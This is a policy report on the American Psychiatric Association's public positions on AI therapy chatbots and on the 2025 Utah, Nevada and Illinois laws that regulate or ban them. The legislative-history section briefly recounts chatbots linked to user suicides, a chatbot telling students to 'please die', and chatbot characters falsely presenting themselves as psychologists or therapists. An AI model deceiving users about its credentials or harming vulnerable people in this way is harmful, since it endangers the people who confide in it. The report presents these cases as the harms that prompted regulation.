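# The American Psychiatric Association and state laws restricting AI therapy chatbots

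## What the American Psychiatric Association has said about AI therapy

In 2025 Utah, Nevada and Illinois enacted the first US state laws aimed at artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act as therapists. Utah regulates these systems, while Nevada and Illinois forbid anyone to offer them as therapy. Other states followed, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted seven with bans by 10 November 2026. The American Psychiatric Association (APA), the national society of psychiatrists, has said almost nothing publicly about the state laws. Its public statements on AI therapy are mostly requests to the federal government.

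A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI system that its maker presents, or its users could reasonably understand, as treating or managing a mental health condition. Makers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT don't present them this way, though many people use them for this purpose. In *Written Statement of John Torous*, Torous (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that, according to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, more than a million people a week have conversations with the chatbot that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Torous directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and appears repeatedly in the APA's dealings with AI.

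State licensing and federal device regulation are both relevant to therapy chatbots. State boards decide who may practise as a therapist and can take a licence away. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software. Whether software counts as a device depends mainly on whether its maker presents it as a way to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency distinguishes software that is not a device, low-risk functions on which it chooses not to enforce its rules, and devices that need review before sale. By November 2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI, the kind that composes new text, for a mental health condition. In 2026 an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had authorized no AI chatbots, as the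 trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

Most products that people use as therapists fall between FDA regulation and state licensing. Torous described companies that advertise help with stress but not anxiety, or with mood but not depression, so that the FDA treats their products as "wellness" products. One patient had found a disclaimer in which users promise to ignore any medical advice the chatbot gives. State boards had no clear authority over such products either, because legislatures wrote licensing laws for human practitioners. Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) that the recent bans largely rest on that same licensing power.

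The APA was founded in 1844 and had more than 40,400 physician members in April 2026, according to its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). Its district branches, which are affiliated state or regional societies such as the Illinois Psychiatric Society, do much of its work in state capitals. They follow and lobby on bills in their own legislatures, while the national office handles Congress and the federal agencies and supports the branches. *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill*, a February 2024 article, advised members who wanted a say in state or federal AI policy to contact their district branch's leaders or the APA's national policy team. The national record alone is therefore not enough to establish what psychiatrists did about a particular state bill.

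### Two associations with one abbreviation

The American Psychological Association, which represents psychologists, also goes by "APA." Psychologists, unlike psychiatrists, are not physicians, and the two associations have separate staffs and policies. The psychologists' association has been much more vocal about therapy chatbots, and readers easily mistake its statements for those of the psychiatrists' association.

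In February 2025 Arthur C. Evans Jr., chief executive of the American Psychological Association, warned a panel of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. He cited court cases involving two teenagers who had consulted supposed psychologists on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). That November the association issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, titled *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). Vaile Wright, its senior director for health care innovation, also used the abbreviation "APA" in testimony to Congress, referring to "the APA and its psychological scientists" (*Written Testimony of Vaile Wright*, 2025).

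Official documents can add to the confusion between the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association, which share the initials APA. Both spoke at the FDA's advisory committee meeting of 6 November 2025. The FDA's summary gives the psychologists' association its full name but identifies the psychiatrists' speaker, several pages later, only as being from "the APA". News coverage of state laws also tends to give the psychologists' association more prominence. Stateline's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) quotes it at length but does not quote the psychiatrists' association.

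### The 2024 position statement

Well before the first state law, the APA warned in a letter that patients with poor access to care might end up with a lower-quality automated substitute, and that insufficiently tested technology could widen health disparities. Psychiatric News reported the letter in *APA's Government, Policy, and Advocacy Update (November 2023)* (2023).

By February 2024, the APA's expert members were working out a policy. *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill* reports that they wanted clinicians to keep control of clinical decisions, and that they wanted informed consent, data protection and research into bias and effectiveness. The APA also wrote in the article that "chatbot" psychotherapy, unlike software that supports a clinician's decisions, did not fit existing regulatory pathways. State legislatures took up essentially this problem a year later, though the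 APA had proposed no state remedy for it.

In March 2024 the APA adopted a position statement on augmented intelligence. The American Medical Association also prefers this term, which presents software as an aid to a clinician's judgment. Position statements are the APA's formal means of making policy. They pass through the Assembly, which represents the district branches, and the Board of Trustees. They then govern what officers and staff may say in the association's name, but they do not bind legislators or companies.

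This may have given lawmakers little guidance. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a 50-state review by Shumate, Torous and others (2025), found that both associations had issued "mainly limited position statements" rather than detailed practice guidelines or public policy recommendations. That was a reasonable assessment of the first half of 2025, but it needed qualifying by the time the review appeared on 31 October, because the APA had sent the FDA a letter with quite specific requests two weeks earlier.

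### Requests to the FDA in autumn 2025

On 17 October 2025 the APA wrote to the FDA ahead of the advisory committee's meeting on generative AI devices for mental health. The letter, the American Psychiatric Association's *Comments on Docket No. FDA–2025–N–2338* (2025), bears the signature of its chief executive, Marketa Wills, and makes five main requests:

- a framework for judging safety and effectiveness, with validated psychiatric questionnaires (such as the PHQ-9 for depression) and continued surveillance once a product is on sale;
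- evidence that a system works fairly across demographic, cultural and diagnostic groups;
- a standard label disclosing training data, intended scope, limitations and the uncertainty of outputs;
- rules on whether patient data stay on a local device or go to the cloud, and a ban on using the data for marketing or retraining without explicit consent;
- a shift of liability from clinicians and health systems to developers.

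All five concern the conditions a device must meet to enter the market and stay there. In the letter, the APA neither mentions state law nor asks the FDA to keep AI therapy off the market altogether.

The APA addressed its liability request to the FDA, but malpractice and product liability in the United States are mostly matters of state law, so the FDA could not reassign them by itself. The complaint behind the request has support from Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily, who told the FDA's committee that the organisations deploying these tools typically carry the liability, not the developers. But FDA review could also work against the APA's aim. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned at the same meeting that a company might use an FDA authorization as a defence when an injured user sought redress. A state legislature can write liability rules directly,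 but the APA's letter did not ask one to do so.

Brooke Trainum, the APA's senior director of practice policy, spoke to the committee on 6 November. Trainum's slides, *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health* (2025), end with six recommendations: standard "AI facts" labels, patient-centred design, development with mental health experts and diverse patient groups, mandatory clinical involvement in high-risk contexts, more research, and surveillance after sale. Trainum also asked regulators to distinguish clearly between wellness products and medical treatment, noting that wellness products collect sensitive information that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not protect. The slides do not mention state law.

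Trainum's spoken remarks went further than the slides. Craven (2025) reported in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* that Trainum wanted safeguards even for the lowest-risk uses, such as administrative tasks, and urged regulators to "restrict implementation at this time for high-risk models that are causing harm". Trainum also held that the public should have no access to a tool when the risk is too high. These remarks are the closest the APA's national record comes to a call for a ban. They still fall short of the Nevada and Illinois approach, since Trainum was speaking to a federal agency about medical devices, and "at this time" leaves room for products that are later shown to be safe.

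The case for restriction rested on the claim that no high-quality research shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Another speaker, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, gave the committee a near-counterexample. Jacobson's team had trained a chatbot, Therabot, on expert-written material based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a randomized trial, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly, according to the FDA's summary, but the comparison group was a waitlist. Torous raised this objection before Congress twelve days later about a chatbot trial that Torous did not name, saying that everything beats a waitlist in clinical research. Therabot's result is evidence that a supervised chatbot can do better than no treatment. It does not show whether such a chatbot does better than an ordinary self-help app or as well as a therapist. Trainum's request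 for larger samples and proper controls addressed that question.

The psychologists' association was somewhat more positive about chatbots that day. Vaile Wright said FDA-regulated mental health chatbots were likely in the future, Craven reported, and asked for a public list of cleared products so that patients and clinicians could identify them. Both speakers worried about users forming one-sided attachments to chatbots and wanted stronger monitoring of the products after sale.

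The American Psychiatric Association (2025) made its third and most technical request on 26 November, in response to an FDA inquiry about measuring AI devices in real use. The APA asked for standard safety measures, including how often a device misses a critical condition, and for evaluation to begin within three months and continue as the underlying model changes. It also wanted an emergency stop that would suspend the AI function while someone investigates a worrying pattern, a right for clinicians to override outputs, and error rates broken down by race, gender, age and coexisting illness. The association wrote that AI should support a psychiatrist's judgment and not replace it.

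One passage of the letter concerns products outside the FDA's regulation of medical devices. The APA observed that many generative AI products will never count as medical devices because their makers sell them for wellness, and that some may still imitate treatment for people with symptoms. It wanted those products evaluated and monitored too, against a standard for harms such as suicidal thinking, but did not say who should do the monitoring. The APA did not mention the state laws that had begun to cover these products, although all three of the 2025 statutes had been enacted by then. The letter opens with a complaint about "fragmented and often inconsistent" oversight, but this refers to AI devices in clinical care generally, and nothing in the letter connects it to the states.

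### The 2026 member survey

The APA surveyed its practising members in the United States and Canada between 10 January and 1 February 2026, and more than 2,000 psychiatrists replied. WNBC, a New York television station, used the answers in a news series in February, and the APA published them in its April release. Of the respondents, 86% favoured evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, 83% stronger data privacy, 78% age restrictions on chatbots, and 77% mandatory FDA clearance for AI therapy apps.

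Forty percent of respondents judged AI-assisted therapy riskier than traditional care, 38% thought it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. Majorities expected AI to be useful in treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), but 59% said it would not be useful for eating disorders. Half predicted that AI would worsen society's mental health, and about a quarter predicted that it would improve it. Many psychiatrists therefore seem to expect that AI could help in the clinic but do harm outside it. These views fit the demand for FDA clearance better than they fit a blanket prohibition, though neither the release nor the accompanying fact sheet reports any question about prohibition or about a state law.

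The APA's release and its fact sheet, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), give different figures from the same survey for psychiatrists' own use of AI. In the release, 26% use it for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks. In the fact sheet, the figures are 20% and 12%, and 40% of respondents have not used AI in their practice at all. Neither document explains the difference, and the 40% is hard to reconcile with the release's opening statement that most psychiatrists do not use AI in practice. The answers on regulation are identical in both.

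These poll results are not APA policy. The fact sheet notes that they reflect respondents' views, and only roughly one in twenty APA members responded. The APA published no response rate, so readers can't tell whether psychiatrists with strong feelings about AI were more likely to answer. More importantly, a poll records what individuals prefer at one moment, whereas a position statement commits the association after its governing bodies have debated and approved it. An APA lobbyist could cite the 77% to a legislator as evidence of opinion in the profession, but could not say on that basis alone that the APA supports a bill.

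### The national record on state laws

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) came closest to a national position on state regulation in its podcast *What Psychiatrists Need to Know About AI with Dr. John Torous*, recorded some time after the survey. Torous, who appeared as chair of the APA's new Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology, said that some states take a more conservative approach to chatbots and others a more liberal one. The council, Torous said, would work with the APA's local branches to help ensure that state regulation "makes sense", is safe for patients and rests on evidence. Torous did not name any statute or say which approach was right.

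In the same conversation, Torous doubted that technical barriers alone keep anyone safe, citing early data from Australia in which social media use among some teenagers rose after a ban. Torous was discussing children and parental controls, so the remark is little evidence of Torous's view of laws against AI therapy. Torous said more bluntly that every chatbot people currently use for mental health is a wellness or consumer product, whatever its marketing implies, and that none offers a doctor–patient relationship.

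Torous also testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November 2025, but in a personal capacity, so the testimony does not represent the APA's position on state laws. It lists Torous's hospital and Harvard titles and mentions the APA only once, where Torous describes having led, as a member, the creation of the association's framework for evaluating technology. Torous criticised the "patchwork" of state rules on AI in mental health, arguing that it limits what regulators can achieve, and asked Congress to back the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institutes of Health.

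Shumate and co-authors, whose review Torous cited on the patchwork of state laws, searched a legislative database for bills introduced in all 50 states from January 2022 to 19 May 2025. Of the 793 bills they found, 143 could affect AI in mental health, 28 explicitly mentioned mental health uses, and 20 had become law. They described clinicians' public comment on specific bills as "muted". Their search ended before Nevada and Illinois enacted their laws, so this description cannot cover the last stages of those two campaigns.

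A search of the APA's public material up to December 2026 found no statement, testimony or model bill from the national association on state chatbot laws. The search covered its letters and slides to the FDA, the survey documents, the podcast, the *Summer 2026 Update* (2026) for members, and the resource page *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Care*, which links to guidance on topics such as privacy, note-taking software and AI prescribing. The only model bill on AI and mental health it found was the *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, a draft on the website of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model legislation among state lawmakers. The APA may have discussed the state laws in Assembly papers or council minutes, or left them to its district branches. The lack of a public statement is not evidence that it supports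 or opposes them.

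## What the Utah, Nevada and Illinois laws restrict

Utah allows companies to sell therapy chatbots if they follow rules on disclosure, data and advertising. Nevada and Illinois prohibit companies from offering them and also limit how clinicians use AI. The same product can therefore comply with Utah's disclosure rules but be illegal in Illinois, as Quartz (2026) pointed out.

| | Utah (HB 452) | Nevada (AB 406) | Illinois (HB 1806) |
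|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Therapy chatbots | Legal, with conditions | Illegal | Illegal |
| Clinicians' use of AI | No new limits | Administrative support only | Administrative and "supplementary" support |
| Enforcer | Division of Consumer Protection | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
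| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

### Utah's conditions for therapy chatbots

HB 452's sponsor, Jefferson Moss, distinguished AI tools that clinicians use to summarise sessions from those that consumers use directly, like a "therapist in your pocket". The bill covers only the consumer tools, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025).

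The Utah Legislature's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) defines a "mental health chatbot" by two requirements. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also represent that the product can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertising. The definition excludes software that only delivers scripted material, such as guided meditations, or only connects people with human therapists.

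The bill's definition of generative AI also requires the system to work "with limited or no human oversight". In the trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, a human monitored every interaction, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), an Associated Press report. A company that supervised its product this closely might argue that the law does not apply to it. The law sets no threshold for how much oversight is enough.

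A chatbot that does meet the definition must disclose clearly that it is AI and not a human at three moments:

- before the user can access its features;
- at the start of a conversation, if the user has not opened it in the previous seven days;
- whenever the user asks whether AI is involved.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the chapter of the state code that HB 452 created, bars the supplier from selling users' health information or anything they type into the chatbot, or sharing either with third parties. The exceptions cover only health information. A health care provider may request it with the user's consent, and a health plan may receive it at the user's request. A contractor may receive what the chatbot needs to work, but then both companies must follow federal health privacy rules as if the supplier were a hospital or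 insurer.

The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise or to tailor the advertisements, but may use it to decide when to promote the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still recommend a particular licensed professional.

The Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines and can also go to court, where a judge may order a supplier to give up money it made by breaking the law. Violating such an order can cost a further $5,000.

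### Utah's affirmative defense

HB 452 also gives suppliers an affirmative defense, a set of facts that defeats liability if the defendant proves them. The legislature put the defense in section 58-60-118, among the professional licensing laws, rather than in the chatbot chapter. It applies only to charges under section 58-1-501, the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2026), which covers practising a licensed profession without a licence and unprofessional conduct by licence holders and applicants. A supplier that sells chat logs or fails to disclose that its chatbot is AI can't use the defense against the resulting fine.

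The defense is still useful because, under the licensing law as it has stood since July 2026, a defendant is generally strictly liable in cases that the licensing division brings, so good intentions and reasonable care do not excuse a violation. To use the defense, a supplier must show that it wrote and implemented a safety policy, filed it with the state, and was following all of it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data, its privacy practices and its continuing work on safety.

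The policy must describe 15 procedures, including involving licensed therapists in development and review, responding in real time to acute risks of physical harm, and putting users' mental health ahead of engagement or profit. The most demanding is testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The statute gives no figure for the risk of ordinary therapy and no method for measuring it, so a supplier might have to argue about both after the state has charged it.

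Filing a policy is voluntary and costs $400. On the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026), the supplier certifies that its policy meets the requirements and that its product meets the law's definition of a mental health chatbot. The second certification would make it hard for the supplier to deny later that the rules on data and disclosure apply. The form warns that a deficient filing may forfeit the defense. Naming the therapists who took part is optional. Filing doesn't give the chatbot a licence, and section 58-60-118 states that it does not recognise any chatbot as a licensed therapist.

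Two descriptions of HB 452 could mislead readers about the defense. The bill's introductory summary refers to "rebuttable presumptions", which would favour suppliers more because a presumption holds until someone disproves it, but the operative text requires the supplier to prove the defense. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists the defense under enforcement without mentioning that it applies only to licensing charges. The law as a whole is not a ban, and Ruder correctly left Utah off the list of states that have one.

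### Nevada's limits on claims, programming and clinicians

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits AI companies from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, or that users can obtain such care by talking to a system. Companies also may not present a system, or any avatar within it, as a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. They may not knowingly program a system to make any of these claims itself.

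AB 406 also bars companies that make no such claims from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a human provided it. Professional care means diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illnesses and emotional or behavioral disorders, as clinicians typically do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that Nevada already prohibited providing such care without a licence, and that using AI created no exception. AB 406 therefore makes the prohibition explicit for AI companies and adds marketing rules and civil penalties.

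The law has a narrowly worded exception for self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care. It protects any "advertisement, statement or representation" about such a product but doesn't clearly exempt the product itself from the rule on programming. The exception for clinicians' administrative software, by contrast, expressly covers "offering or operating" an AI system. A company might therefore be free to advertise a self-help chatbot but still have to argue that it had not programmed the chatbot to provide care.

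Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may use it for administrative support and for anything else allowed by a policy that AB 406 requires the state's Department of Education to write. The Division of Public and Behavioral Health must publish advice for people who use AI while seeking relief from a mental health condition.

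Clinicians, including psychiatrists, may not use AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative support such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, but they must check the accuracy of its output for billing and notes. A clinician who breaks these rules faces discipline from a licensing board.

### Illinois's rule that a professional must conduct therapy

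The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or HB 1806, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes it as the nation's first direct restriction on AI therapy, but Nevada's ban took effect a month earlier.

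Illinois defines therapy more broadly than Nevada does. Its definition includes services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health, and "improve" could cover almost any wellness app. The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. The House sponsor, Bob Morgan, said people in Illinois would still have access to relaxation and calming apps, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), published by the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the Act.

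Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but may not allow it to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Human review makes a difference only for treatment plans and recommendations. A professional may not use software to detect a client's mood, even if they check every result. These limits apply to psychiatric nurses but not to psychiatrists, because the Act's list of licensed professionals excludes physicians, as the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

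If a professional records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the client must then agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

In practice, Illinois and Nevada differ most clearly on ambient scribes, which record a visit and use AI to draft the note. Illinois treats preparing therapy notes as supplementary support, so a therapist may use a scribe with the client's written consent. Nevada's AB 406 doesn't require consent, but it is less clear that it permits scribes at all. Its examples of administrative support include organising and managing session notes but not writing them, and a scribe that listens to a session could count as AI used "in connection with" care. But the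 examples are not exhaustive, and the duty to check accuracy extends to information that AI has "generated" for administrative support, which suggests the legislature expected AI to write some of the record.

HB 1806 also affects therapists who do not use AI. Baker Donelson observed that it allows disclosure of client records only "as required" under the state's mental health confidentiality law, which could rule out disclosures that that law permits but does not require.

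### Two products under the three laws

Suppose a company sells an app as an "AI therapist" for anxiety. The app asks about symptoms and leads users through exercises a therapist might use, with no human involved.

Utah would allow the app. It meets both parts of the definition, so the company would have to make the disclosures and follow the rules on data and advertising. The company might also file a policy in case the licensing division accused it of practising therapy without a licence. HB 452 does not settle whether running a chatbot counts as practising a profession.

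In Nevada, the app's name alone would break the rule on claims, and its exercises would probably break the rule on programming. Illinois would treat the app as therapy that no licensed professional conducts. Hiring a therapist to supervise the conversations would not make it legal, because the state bars professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Neither state makes an exception for a chatbot that has done well in a clinical trial or has FDA authorization. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory developed Therabot, complained to the Associated Press that Illinois offered no clear way to submit evidence that an app is safe and effective.

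The size of a penalty is hard to predict in all three states because the statutes set maximum amounts per violation but don't specify whether each user, conversation or advertisement counts separately. Illinois, however, bases the amount on the degree of harm and the circumstances, and its regulator must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty.

The company might then rename its app a "self-care companion", add a disclaimer and leave the exercises unchanged. The app would probably still meet Utah's definition, since a reasonable person could believe that it helped with anxiety. A Nevada regulator could no longer point to explicit claims, but could argue that the company had specifically programmed the app to treat an anxiety disorder. The company would reply that the exercises were self-help for everyday worry.

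The Illinois law is less clear. Its self-help exception covers "materials" and "resources", which may or may not include a chatbot that responds to each user individually. Baker Donelson warned that advertising "24/7 emotional support" to Illinois users could count as offering AI therapy, and noted that the Act does not define "provide", "advertise" or "offer". When the Daily Herald asked whether disclaimers would be enough, Mario Treto Jr., the secretary of IDFPR, declined to discuss specific examples and said he would follow "the letter of the law".

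A general-purpose chatbot is more likely to fall outside all three laws. For example, a chatbot whose maker advertises it for writing and research might reply sympathetically and suggest breathing exercises when a user tells it about nightly panic attacks.

A chatbot's conversations may well resemble those with a therapist even if its maker has made no claim about therapy. Whether Utah's law applies then depends on whether a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can help manage or treat a mental health condition. A regulator could point to the many people who already use such chatbots this way, while the maker could answer that people confide in many things without considering them treatment.

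In Nevada, the word "specifically" helps the maker because it built the chatbot to respond to almost any subject. The maker would have a weaker argument if it had added a counseling mode or trained the chatbot to carry out a course of therapy. If the chatbot falsely told a user that it was a psychologist, liability could depend on what the maker knew about such answers, because the rule on claims covers statements that a company knowingly causes its system to make.

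Illinois's law is more ambiguous. It could cover a chatbot that isn't marketed as therapy, since a company can "provide" a service without advertising it, and calming a frightened user arguably improves that person's mental health. On a narrower reading, it covers only companies that intend to provide therapy services. That reading seems more natural because the Act refers to services provided "to" diagnose, treat or improve, but the wording doesn't rule out the broader one. The Associated Press likewise concluded that many of the new state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots. A user might get much the same advice from the general-purpose chatbot as from the anxiety app, but only the app is clearly illegal in Nevada and Illinois.

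### How companies and regulators have responded

Ash, marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked new users in Illinois within days. Its pop-up message said the state was still "figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). By September 2025 it was urging people to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that it said banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Ash has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the law does treat the two differently.

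The chatbot app Earkick stayed available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the state's law "very muddy" and said the app does not diagnose anyone. The company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, but adopted the term to appear in searches after users put it in their reviews. In September 2025 it dropped the language again, replacing "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". The Associated Press reported no change to how the chatbot worked. If changes like this satisfy regulators, the bans may affect how companies describe these products more than the conversations people have with them.

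Illinois enforces its Act in response to complaints, according to the Daily Herald. A few news searches up to December 2026 found no penalty under any of the three laws, but regulators may have opened investigations or settled cases without publicity.

State officials have also pursued chatbot companies under older laws, as PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) described in July. Eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Illinois joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general who sought protections for users' data in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves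 as psychologists and therapists, but bases the states' concerns on consumer protection and privacy. The therapy Act assigns enforcement to IDFPR, not the attorney general.

Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law against the same company, Character.AI, in May 2026. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asked a court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. Under the licensing law, the state does not have to show that the chatbot injured anyone.

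## Who shaped the laws and how they treat psychiatrists

The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) campaigned for both the Nevada and the Illinois bans. No psychiatric association appears in the legislative records found for either state, but those records have gaps. The two laws treat psychiatrists in opposite ways. Nevada lists them first among the clinicians who must limit their use of AI. Illinois initially listed physicians too, but removed them about six weeks later.

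### NASW's case in Nevada

AB 406 began largely as a school bill. The version the Nevada Legislature first printed, in March 2025, would have required public schools to hold a mental health assembly every three months and to excuse absences for bereavement, bullying or mental health treatment. It also contained limits on AI. An amendment in April removed most of the school provisions, but the bill stayed with the education committees of both chambers. Medical associations may have been less likely to notice it there than in a health committee.

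The Assembly's education committee heard the bill on 3 April. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Agenda* (2025) lists it for that day, but a search found no minutes, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Makes various changes relating to health* (2025), links to none. The witnesses are therefore unknown.

The Senate hearing on 7 May is better documented. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025), NASW's lobbyist, Tessyn Opferman, opened the presentation, and Kyle Hillman, executive director of its Nevada chapter, went through the bill section by section. The sponsor, Assemblymember Jovan Jackson, who had provided mental health services for about a decade, joined them later. Six more people spoke, all in favour. They were representatives of the state's school boards, its school superintendents and the Children's Advocacy Alliance, a clinical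 social worker, and two people who gave no affiliation. The minutes list no psychiatric association among the witnesses and no letter from one, since the only exhibit for AB 406 is an amendment from NASW, but this doesn't show whether Nevada's psychiatrists liked the bill.

Opferman said two apps, Earkick and Sintelly, advertised themselves as therapists although no human dealt with the client. She also warned that insurers saw AI as a cheaper kind of therapy. Hillman brought up the privacy of recorded sessions and contrasted clinicians' thousands of supervised hours with "somebody in their basement with an algorithm". He said the bill would also protect licensed professionals.

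The worst harms that Opferman and Hillman described came from chatbots that were not sold as therapy. Opferman told senators about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using Character.AI. Hillman mentioned a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot Eliza, and a Google chatbot that told students seeking homework help to "please die". Yet Opferman, Hillman and Jackson assured the committee that people could still use chatbots as friends or companions. AB 406's rule against presenting an avatar as a therapist might cover some Character.AI characters, but not companions that are presented as something else.

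NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* states that the chapter led the campaign and that its members helped draft the bill. The chapter's work overlapped with the campaign in Illinois, where Hillman was also director of legislative affairs for the NASW chapter. When a senator asked whether the Nevada bill followed a template, Hillman said that it was moving through the Illinois General Assembly, that a Republican had introduced it in Louisiana, and that other NASW chapters were talking to their legislators. He used his Illinois title when he praised that state's law in the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Villivalam law to safeguard residents from use of AI* (2025). Before the governor signed it, Hillman had defended it to The Center Square, a news service, as a way to keep AI tools under professional supervision. NASW-Illinois' *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan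 Support* announced the bill's passage alongside an appeal for new members.

Nevada's bill is mainly about what AI companies claim and program, while Illinois's is mainly about who conducts the therapy, so the two were not copies of each other, despite Hillman's answer.

### Changes in the Nevada Senate

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, did not testify on 7 May but obtained two changes to the bill's definitions, both with NASW's agreement. One replaced a description of AI as technology that can "simulate human intelligence" with a more technical definition, to match other bills of that session. The other changed the definition of an AI provider from anyone who "owns, operates or controls" a system to anyone who "operates or provides" one, the wording in the enacted law. A company that owns a system but leaves others to run and supply it is therefore less likely to be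 covered by the law. A psychiatric society could also have influenced the text without testifying.

Senator Robin Titus, a family doctor, raised the main objection at the hearing. The committee was considering the version of the bill that the Nevada Legislature had reprinted in April, which required clinicians to check the accuracy of anything AI produced for any administrative purpose. Titus asked why that should include scheduling and tracking reports, and called the requirement an overreach.

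Hillman answered with a case in which a clinician entered one sentence saying that a client had talked about their father. The software then wrote notes about abuse by the father that had never come up in the sessions. The case is a good reason to check clinical notes but not appointment lists, and Opferman agreed to look for narrower wording. The Senate adopted an amendment on 19 May, and the enacted Nevada law requires checks only on AI output for billing and session notes. The Senate also removed an exception for faith-based counseling by clergy, which Hillman had defended at the hearing. The bill texts include no reason for that change.

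The Assembly passed the bill 42–0 in April, and the Senate passed the amended version 20–1 on 21 May. FastDemocracy lists the 20 senators who voted yes but not the one who voted no. Titus is not on the list and so evidently voted no, even though the Senate had already narrowed the duty to check.

Nevada's AB 406 requires psychiatrists who treat depression to follow its limits on AI, but not family doctors who treat the same illness. The law defines a provider of mental and behavioral health care through a list that begins with psychiatrists and also includes psychologists, social workers, psychiatric nurses and several kinds of counselor, but not physicians in other specialties. Titus, who had told the committee about treating depressed patients, seemed to expect the duty to apply to family doctors.

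### The argument over future tools

The committee's chair, Senator Angela Taylor, supported the bill's aim but worried that it could block useful tools. Nevada's legislature would not meet again for two years, so if a helpful tool appeared in six months, she said, Nevadans would have to wait another year and a half for it. She added that some people might prefer the distance such a tool offers, as some already prefer telehealth.

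Jackson replied that human clinicians could still use AI as a tool as it improved. This overstated what the bill allowed, because AB 406 limits clinicians to administrative uses. A Nevada psychiatrist could not legally use an AI system to treat panic attacks, however good it became. Opferman said that research could continue and that legislators could revisit the law in two years. That answer was more accurate, but it conceded the delay that worried Taylor.

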